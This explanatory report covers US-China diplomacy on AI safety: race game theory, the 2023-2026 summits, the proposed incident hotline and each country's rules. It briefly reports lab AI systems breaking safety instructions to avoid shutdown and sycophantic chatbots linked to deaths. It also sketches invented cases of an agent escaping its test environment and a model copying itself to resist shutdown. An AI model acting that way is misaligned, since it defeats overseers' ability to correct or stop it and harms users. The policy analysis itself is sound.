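# Shared US-China commitments on safe and ethical AI, and the outside pressure for them

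## The argument for a joint strategy, and the terms it uses

The United States and China build almost all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they are rivals in trade, military power and AI itself. Many scientists, diplomats and analysts still argue that the two governments should manage the dangers of AI together, based on shared commitments to make the technology safe and ethical. Could two powers that disagree on most other things build a common policy on those commitments?

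The case for starting with the United States and China rests mostly on their share of computing hardware. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly set up in 2025, reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. These figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). Newer data centres will have changed them, and they exclude any secret machines, but the imbalance is large enough that it would remain even if the figures were off by a good deal. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover roughly nine tenths of the hardware on which anyone could train a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at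 the time.

### Four premises

The argument for a joint strategy needs four things to be true, and its advocates differ in which of them they stress:

1. Both governments want to avoid some of the same harms.
2. Agreement among scientists convinces both governments that those harms are real and shared.
3. Other states can raise the cost of refusing.
4. The two governments can make the resulting promises hold.

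The premise about common harms requires only that Washington and Beijing fear some of the same accidents, not that they want the same future. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing writes that no country can manage the worst risks alone, and that trouble in cyber operations, biological research, autonomous weapons or disinformation could quickly spread from one country to others. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that states with opposed views of the world have still worked together on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation. He also quotes Donald Trump, who expressed the attitude that stands in the way when he told reporters in July 2026, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period."

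A common danger has no effect on policy unless both governments believe it is real, and scientists can help convince them. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) included a warning from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Xinhua is China's state news agency, so China's official media do carry such warnings. That is weak evidence about what China's leaders believe, and even weaker evidence about what they would give up because of it.

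Other states have little frontier hardware, but they can offer or withhold markets, votes and standing. Some have started to act. Barbados and the UN called a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown for 23 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). It is less clear whether most governments would use their influence to promote safety. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the consultations before the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, governments put capacity-building (help with skills, data and computing power) first, while most other groups put safety first. A country that wants this help from Washington or Beijing may hesitate to press either of them on safety.

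Many people think it is hopeless to expect the US and China to make promises that hold. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that an international treaty on safety "seems fanciful to me".

Some of the four premises matter more to the argument than others. Without common harms, only pressure from third countries would remain, and it would have little influence on two powers with nine tenths of the computing power. Much of the argument could still hold if promises were unreliable, because each government might guard against the harms in its own interest.

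### Safety and ethics

AI safety means preventing serious harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI systems, or from loss of control over them. Loss of control occurs when people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. AI ethics concerns the values AI should respect, such as rights, fairness, privacy, human responsibility and a fair share of the benefits.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI collected evidence of both safety and ethical problems. In laboratory settings, AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, which is a safety problem whatever one's politics. The panel also found growing evidence that poorly designed systems can produce discriminatory outcomes. A hiring program that marks down applicants from one group wrongs them even if it never malfunctions. Some cases are both safety and ethical problems. The panel links sycophantic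 chatbots, which reinforce what users already believe whether or not it is true, to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. This is a safety matter because the harm is grave and follows from a fault in the system's behaviour, but it also raises the ethical question of what a company owes to vulnerable people who trust its product.

Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, describes AI safety as the effort to make systems work as intended without dangerous spillovers. He leaves biased algorithms and privacy to each country's regulators, but argues that a model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon or automate cyberattacks endangers people everywhere. On this view, the two countries need a joint policy on safety but can handle ethics separately.

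That distinction is a little too sharp, because how countries divide the benefits of AI is both an ethical and an international question. Judging by the UN consultations, it is the question many governments care about most. But American policy has moved in Castro's direction, and safety now has much more support in Washington than ethics. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes an administration that cares about bias and privacy only so far as they affect the AI race. It has narrowed the government's work on AI standards to cybersecurity and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

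### Five degrees of commitment

"Commitment" can mean anything from a conversation to a treaty. For example, the US and Chinese governments might discuss the risk that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, or they might sign a treaty to address it.

At a minimum, the two governments could exchange information. American and Chinese officials would tell each other how they test models for this ability, and neither side would promise anything. Parallel measures go a step further: each government gets its own developers to run such tests, for its own reasons, and would continue if the other stopped. A political commitment adds a public promise, such as a statement by both presidents that no company will release an untested model. It creates no legal duty, and the main consequence of breaking it is embarrassment. Under a shared standard, both sides apply the same test with the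 same pass mark, so officials in Washington can interpret a result from Shanghai. A treaty makes the promise binding under international law.

The steps run roughly from easiest to hardest, but there are exceptions. Engineers could agree on a common test that has no legal force, and a treaty signed by diplomats could be too vague for anyone to test compliance.

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes starting with the easier measures. Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. His approach, "AI safety in parallel", combines exchanging information with steps that each country takes because its own security requires them. He treats binding agreements as a bonus. His main reason is that even the leading scientists do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful, so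 he thinks it matters far more that both countries get better at this than that they do the same things. He adds that a government with no information about the other side's testing will assume the worst and speed up.

One difficulty is that working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it. Sheehan answers with a rule of thumb that if a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to have it. He concedes that the whole approach may not be enough.

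The two sides talk through two kinds of channel. Official dialogue, or Track 1, takes place between governments. Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, brings together experts who do not speak for their governments, so they can suggest ideas that officials could not, but they cannot promise anything. Sheehan would use Track 2 for the less sensitive subjects. He does not think either channel depends on trust. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", their American counterparts cannot simply believe it, but they can often tell from a long technical conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about it.

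### When restraint pays

The usual objection to this uses the prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment from the 1950s. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces it to RAND itself, an American policy research organisation. In this invented example, each country either restrains its AI development or races ahead, and the numbers give the value of each outcome, with the American score first.

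| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States scores 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both countries race and score 1 each, when they could have scored 3 each by holding back. Promising to hold back does not help, since each side does better by breaking the promise.

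Now suppose that winning alone is itself dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that if the United States goads China into a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, it could lose, it could provoke a war that might turn nuclear, or the AI could escape human control. War and loss of control threaten the country in front as well as the one behind. So let racing alone be worth 2 instead of 5, and call the probability that the other side restrains *p*. Then:

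- restraint is worth 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*
- racing is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = *p* + 1

Restraint is at least as good as racing when 3*p* is at least *p* + 1, or when *p* is at least one half. The game has become a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to restrain itself if it expects the other to do the same, and to race if it expects the other to race.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this accurately describes a race to superintelligence. Their example uses the same numbers, except that joint restraint is worth 10 to each side. With that value, a one-in-nine chance that the other side will hold back is enough to justify restraint. The worse a joint race looks compared with joint restraint, the less confidence each government needs in the other, and the less perfect inspections have to be. They also show how a government could accept the danger and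 race anyway. If Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not, and regards the two disasters as equally bad, it goes ahead.

Each premise of the argument is a claim that something can change one or more of these numbers. If the two governments face common harms, the payoff for racing alone falls from 5 towards 2. Scientists can influence what each government *believes* that payoff to be. When both governments hear the same warning, *p* may also rise, because each can guess that the other has recalculated. Other states can reduce the payoff for racing alone through outside pressure. If they lowered it by one more point, from 2 to 1, restraint would be the better choice at a probability of one third. Promises that hold raise *p* directly. They also raise the 0 that a country gets for holding back while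 the other races, because a country that learns early of the other's cheating can resume work before it falls far behind. Raising that 0 to one half instead would also lower the required probability to one third.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell and colleagues (2019) gave a very similar list for AI companies. They found that cooperation is more likely when trust is high (*p* in the example), the shared gains are large (the 3), a company loses little if it cooperates and the other side doesn't (the 0), cheating brings little gain (the 5), and everyone loses heavily if all of them cheat (the 1).

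Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a fuller model to work out how bad a catastrophe would have to be for states to pause. Two states either pause or race, and a racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for everybody. *C* is the harm from that catastrophe, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas imply that both states race if *C* is below about 1.6, and that each would pause even if the other raced if *C* is above about 8.9. Between those values, each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A state that trails needs a higher *C* than the leader before it will pause, which makes a joint pause harder to reach given the 75% and 15% shares of computing power. Root (2026),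 in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of *C* are rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, an American executive order and new AI safety institutes. Most of these examples come from the United States and Britain, so they are weak evidence of opinion in Beijing.

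All these models treat a country as one player, which leaves out the companies. The UN panel traced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025 to the private sector, where firms decide on safeguards and release dates. The Chinese government and Chinese companies may also have different goals. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher testifying to Congress, said that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. But Roussel and colleagues note that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. They also acknowledge leaving out domestic politics, such as the possibility that a party facing a presidential election every four years may prefer a quick win to the country's long-term interest.

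Differing values are harder to add to the table, because it gives both countries the same scores and the same two moves. If Beijing is less interested in the prize than Washington assumes, the table's 5 for Beijing is too high. The two countries may also disagree about what counts as restraint. Sheehan describes China's early AI rules as meant to protect the state's control over online information, which many Americans would call censorship, regardless of its effect on safety.

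## What the two governments have agreed so far

Between November 2023 and December 2026, the American and Chinese governments publicly agreed that their officials would talk about the dangers of AI, that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that each side would have a direct line for warning the other of serious AI incidents. American officials say a meeting also produced an understanding about human involvement in major military action, but China's official news report of the meeting does not mention it. The two countries have signed no AI treaty and share no standard for testing AI.

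| Meeting | Promise | Form | Degree of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Hold government talks on AI risk | Separate summaries by each side | Agreement to exchange information |
| Geneva, May 2024 | None; each side explained its approach | Separate summaries | Exchange of information |
| Lima, November 2024 | Keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Matching sentences in separate summaries | Political commitment |
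| Beijing, May 2026 | Communicate about AI risks | Later references by officials | Agreement to exchange information |
| New York, September 2026 | Set up a hotline, according to the American side | Remarks by officials | Exchange of information |
| Washington, September 2026 | Hold a regular dialogue and open an incident channel | Near-identical sentences in separate statements | Political commitment to exchange information |
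| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Adopt "minimum guardrails" and keep humans involved in major military action | American interviews | Political commitment, if China confirms it |

After most of these meetings, the two governments published separate summaries rather than signing a common text. The evidence for a promise is therefore strongest when both summaries state it in similar words.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

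Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Two weeks earlier, both countries had joined a declaration on AI risk at the Bletchley summit in Britain. Press reports before the Woodside meeting had raised hopes of a pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but the presidents did not make one.

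The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Technology officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which had come prepared to discuss technical risks. The Chinese team included officials from science and industry agencies, but its leader was a Foreign Ministry diplomat responsible for relations with North America. In its summary, the US government described an exchange about safety and risk management and said it had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese government's summary complained about American restrictions on its AI industry and said that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing the technology. The two governments issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round.

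Biden and Xi went further when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, at the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Both governments reported afterwards that the two presidents had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This remains the clearest substantive promise about AI that the two countries have made. The United States had already adopted the rule for itself in 2022, so the promise required little new of it, but China had not joined it in affirming the rule before.

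The Lima promise covers only the final decision to launch. An AI system could analyse satellite and radar data, conclude that missiles are on their way and recommend a launch. If a president with a few minutes to decide accepts the recommendation, a human has made the decision, as the two governments promised, but almost everything the president knew came from a machine. The presidents also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but did not explain what that would rule out.

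### Why the talks stopped and restarted

The two governments did not hold a second round of official AI talks for 28 months after Geneva. Donald Trump took office in January 2025 and escalated a trade war with China that year, which left few opportunities for technical talks on any subject. Unofficial contacts continued, such as the dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China listed AI as a promising field for cooperation, but no official AI talks followed.

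The American company Anthropic did most to change this when it announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. Until then, officials who wanted to discuss frontier AI with the other side had to argue largely from predictions. Now they could point to a working system. Banks, hospitals and power companies in both countries run much of the same software, so a criminal group with a similar model could attack either country, or both.

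Misuse by such non-state actors is probably the easiest AI danger for rival governments to discuss, because neither has to accuse the other of anything or admit that its own plans are dangerous. For the same reason, agreement on it proves less than it seems to. Two governments can both want to keep a powerful hacking tool away from criminals while each builds a better one for itself. In the race described earlier, a pact against misuse barely changes what either government would gain by racing alone.

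The evidence that Mythos restarted the talks is mainly the timing and what officials have said since. The two presidents discussed AI in Beijing in May, a month after the announcement. According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), foreign minister Wang Yi said the results of their September meeting included an agreement to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. By then the two governments were also under more public pressure. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, reports that prominent people in technology and politics had called for stricter rules in the weeks before the September agreement.

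Exactly what Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing is less clear. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication about AI risks among the combined results of their May and September meetings. On 24 July, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China was ready to carry out the "important consensus" the two leaders had reached on AI, but he did not say what it was, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026). He was probably referring to the May meeting in Beijing, the only one Trump and Xi had held that year by then.

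In November, Trump looked back on the May summit and instead praised the Board of Trade that followed from it. The public statements support at most the conclusion that the two leaders agreed in Beijing to have their governments talk about AI, and signs of those talks were slow to appear. When asked on 7 September about reports that AI talks would take place within weeks, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson said only that the two sides were in communication on the subject (Shao and Feng, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*).

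### AI joins the trade talks

The talks resumed in New York on 19 and 20 September 2026, as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. Xinhua announced the AI session on 21 September in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Three days later, China's Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva meeting had been the first official AI dialogue of any kind.

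This arrangement solves one of the problems with the Geneva talks. The two delegation heads now have similar jobs, far higher rank than their predecessors, and a working relationship that both presidents depend on. Their governments are more likely to keep a promise made by Bessent or He than one made by a mid-level technology official.

It also creates a new problem, because neither man runs an agency that tests AI models, and AI is now negotiated alongside tariffs, farm exports and rare earths, the metals that American manufacturers buy from China. Either side could hold up AI talks to gain something on trade, and a collapse of the trade talks could end the AI dialogue too. The Commerce Ministry said follow-up would continue within the trade mechanism, which suggests that Beijing is content with this arrangement for now.

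The American and Chinese accounts of the New York talks differed over the most concrete result. Bessent said he had agreed with He on a formal communication mechanism, including an emergency hotline for AI safety incidents. Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026) reports that a *New York Times* reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry to confirm this on 24 September. Global Times' report of the Commerce Ministry's briefing that day mentions the AI dialogue but not the hotline. China publicly confirmed the agreement on 26 September, after the presidents had met. It may simply have wanted to leave the announcement to the leaders. Bessent's account turned out to be right, but the discrepancy is still a reason for caution with later American statements that have no Chinese counterpart.

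### What the leaders said and signed off in Washington

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Early on the second day, Trump wrote that "Super Intelligence (SI)", his new name for AI, would be a big topic, but that he wanted to leave it exactly where it was. Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) quotes him as adding, "That is China's position also. Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the US Department of Justice. He seems to have meant that existing American law, enforced by prosecutors, is enough protection.

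Xi described China's position differently in his remarks at the White House the same day, speaking of a shared "capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and to keep its development under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes this as some openness to setting boundaries, and as part of the first time the two leaders jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. But Xi proposed no specific limit. A government could endorse human control without restricting any model, so the two men differed more in tone than in what they were asking each other to do.

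The two governments then published almost the same agreement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and the statement from China's State Council, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, provide for a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for incidents. The two presidents had therefore made a political commitment, but only to exchange information. Neither text requires a company to test a model, withhold one or report anything.

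The two governments worded the date of the next exchange slightly differently. The White House promised it "by November 2026", which would allow an earlier meeting to count, while the State Council wrote "in November 2026". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also gave November as the date of the next round.

The two governments also differ on what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". China's statement used "AI" throughout the passage on the dialogue. When asked about this, the Foreign Ministry said that it took the American position seriously and respected the American term, and that everyone could discuss the matter further and seek consensus, but it did not adopt the term (Xinhua, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*, 2026). The disagreement could affect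 what a channel for "SI incidents" covers, since it would include no system in use today if "superintelligence" has the meaning researchers give it, but AI in general if it has the meaning the White House intends.

The Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel and was not signed at the summit. The Associated Press found no major breakthrough in the visit and described China's one-page statement as light on detail. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more positive in the same report. He saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two presidents' personal relationship.

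In the weeks that followed, the two governments described the dialogue differently, and China's descriptions grew broader. On 28 September a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China was willing to keep talking through the intergovernmental AI dialogue and repeated that the UN should have the central role in governing AI (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). In October Wang Yi told American visitors that the two countries should go beyond guarding against risks and discuss rules and standards that could apply worldwide (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026).

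Bessent was more specific and less ambitious. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as wanting to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The exchange he described is close to the one on testing methods that Sheehan recommends, and it is the most useful agenda either government has put forward in public. But Bessent did not say that China had accepted it.

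### How the incident channel would work

The incident channel is much less defined than the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, to which some commentators have compared it. The United States and the Soviet Union created their hotline in 1963 through a signed memorandum, whose annex specified the cable routes and the teleprinters at each end. The American and Chinese statements of September 2026 do not identify an office on either side, a type of equipment or an opening date for the AI channel. In his November speech, Bessent still described the channel as something Washington and Beijing were building, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026).

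Which agency would answer a call matters a good deal. Bessent and He negotiated the channel, but a finance ministry is an odd place to send an overnight warning that an AI system has broken into a power grid. A cybersecurity agency would understand the warning better, and a military command could act on it faster. Each would also make the other side worry about a different kind of leak.

Past experience with military hotlines is not encouraging either. A hotline is useful only if someone at the other end is allowed to answer, and when American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

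The threshold for an alert is just as open. Bessent referred to "serious" incidents, and Berkowitz notes that neither the kinds of incident nor the kinds of notification are clear. Three invented cases show why this will be hard to settle:

- An American company's AI agent escapes its test environment and enters computers at a Chinese bank. Washington has a strong reason to call at once, because Beijing might otherwise take the intrusion for a state attack.
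- Criminals use a Chinese open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, to attack hospitals in both countries. Both governments gain from sharing what they know, although Beijing may not like where the conversation leads.
- A model in a laboratory copies itself to another machine and tries to avoid shutdown, and engineers stop it within an hour. Nobody outside has suffered any harm. A report would help the other side prepare for the same failure, but would also reveal how capable the model is.

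The channel seems well suited to the first case, reasonably suited to the second and poorly suited to the third, which is closest to loss of control. Also, if an intelligence agency's own AI tool went astray, its government would have to choose between warning the victim and keeping the operation secret.

A channel for reporting accidents would be useful for preventing an accident from turning into a conflict, even if the two governments agreed on little else. But even a well-run channel would not tell either country whether the other is holding back in the AI race, because the side that has the accident decides whether to report it.

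### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the APEC summit. Three days earlier, the United States had announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The Chinese and American accounts of what the leaders said about AI only partly overlap.

According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks, and should make sure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as something the two leaders agreed. It does report a more general agreement to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xinhua does not say whether the plan will cover AI, though it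 could well do so.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and that both had a strong interest in it. He added that they thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports these remarks, but the exact wording may be unreliable because its quotations read as if someone had translated them into another language and back. For instance, Ng quotes Trump as calling the trade relationship "very lopsided", while BigGo has "very unbalanced". According to BigGo's headline, the two leaders agreed on guardrails, but Trump's remarks describe them as agreeing on their interest in the subject.

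Still, this was a small change from September, when Trump had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. On the day he spoke of minimum guardrails, he also said that he opposed strong regulation meant to control and suppress SI, and would not allow it. The two statements could be consistent if the guardrails were very few, or if they applied to governments and armies but not companies.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and he ranked this among the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If his account is right, the two presidents have extended the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to warfare in general.

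How far the two governments have extended this commitment depends on which of Bessent's statements one uses. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an attack by a thousand drones that each chose their own targets, the last version would permit it because a human launched the operation, but the first would forbid it because the drones would decide whom to strike without a human. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", because an officer who presses a button whenever the computer suggests it is still involved.

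The Xinhua report of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention military AI. This does not prove that Bessent was wrong. The principle fits what Chinese leaders had been saying since September, and Xinhua may have folded it into the sentence on human control. Beijing had also confirmed his hotline within days. But after Lima both governments published the nuclear promise in matching words, while the US treasury secretary reported the Shenzhen understanding on television. Until China publishes the promise too, breaking it would not even embarrass Beijing, since Chinese officials could say that they never agreed to it.

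The same day, Trump, Xi and Russia's president Vladimir Putin released a written declaration in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought, and promised to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no timetable. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) calls the declaration symbolic and reports Putin's remark that it would not force countries to comply. Lack of drafting time is therefore not a convincing explanation for the absence of a written sentence about humans and military AI. If Trump and Xi were willing to sign up to a declaration that weak, they could presumably have written that sentence too.

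Bessent insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect the military understanding. In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. These positions are compatible, because a country can race to build the best model and still require an officer to approve its use in war. But the understanding is narrow, since it covers what armies do with AI and does not limit what companies build.

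### The missing November round and the Miami summit

The agreement's main commitment was to hold an AI dialogue in November, but it is unclear whether the dialogue took place. On 10 November Bessent said that Washington was starting a new round with China on Trump's instructions, and that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview the next day mentions a separate session between officials. Officials may have met quietly around the summit, the two governments may have counted the presidents' own conversation as the promised exchange, or they may have let the date slip.

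Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in mid-December, when the United States hosts the Group of 20 large economies at Trump's golf club in Miami. They could use the meeting to publish the military understanding or to name the offices that will run the incident channel. The known preparations are mostly about trade. The two sides still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what to do about a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both governments might prefer to build trust by starting with something easy. Bessent said he was approaching Miami with "a very realistic point of view".

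## Where American and Chinese ideas of safe and ethical AI overlap

American and Chinese officials will have to base any agreement Trump and Xi reach in Miami on what each country already asks of its own AI companies. Those domestic texts are also a better test of the premise about common harms than summit statements, because regulators and companies have to work with them after the summit ends.

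The American and Chinese texts can agree more or less deeply. The two governments may use the same word for a danger, want the same outcome, test for the danger in the same way, or place similar legal duties on their own companies. Using the same word is by far the easiest of these. The texts share many words but no public test.

### What each country has written down

China's broadest text is the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic paper that its Foreign Ministry issued in October 2023. It calls for AI that stays under human control, for testing matched to the level of risk, and for every country's equal right to develop the technology. The working document is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, produces it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. TC260 has published a new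 version every September since 2024. It released the third on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), nine days before Xi arrived in Washington.

No version of the framework is legally binding, but regulators may still use version 3.0 as a benchmark when they supervise AI products, according to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The binding rules are narrower. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services for the Chinese public but not models a company keeps in-house. Since September 2025, a mandatory national standard described in Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026) has also required companies to label AI-generated content. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*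 notes that after the generative AI rules, the regulator did not rush to add more binding law and instead kept its influence through the yearly framework.

The main federal text in the United States is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can attack computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no power to require a licence.

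The White House finalised this voluntary scheme in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner was still asking which models it covers in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026). He calls it a de facto licensing system, so it may not be voluntary in practice.

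Alongside the order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated those agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Developers may give CAISI models with weakened or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This lets testers see what a model could do if someone removed its safeguards. Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether the order's scheme will connect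 with CAISI's testing or operate in parallel.

Binding American law on frontier models comes from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and to follow what they publish. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must be one in which a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The law does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties.

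This division of legal duties complicates diplomacy. California and New York regulate the dangers of frontier AI but cannot make promises to Beijing. The federal government can, but in December 2025 Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. China's national government could make such promises and impose the duties itself, but it has used its binding AI rules mainly to govern AI services offered to the public and the content they produce.

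### Four dangers side by side

| Danger | Same word? | Same goal? | Same test? | Legal duty on AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | No: China's framework advises filtering training data, American evaluators measure ability | California; New York from 2027 |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Against criminals, but not against each other | No: the American benchmark is secret | California; New York from 2027 |
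| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, but undefined | No | California; New York from 2027 |
| Unreported incidents | Yes | Yes | No common definition of an incident | Both countries, for different events |

**Biological and chemical weapons.** Neither government wants terrorists to get weapons advice from a chatbot. In version 2.0 of the framework, TC260 warned that extremists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably gives it some dangerous knowledge. In the US, Executive Order 14409 does not mention biological weapons, but CAISI's remit and California's definition of catastrophe both include them.

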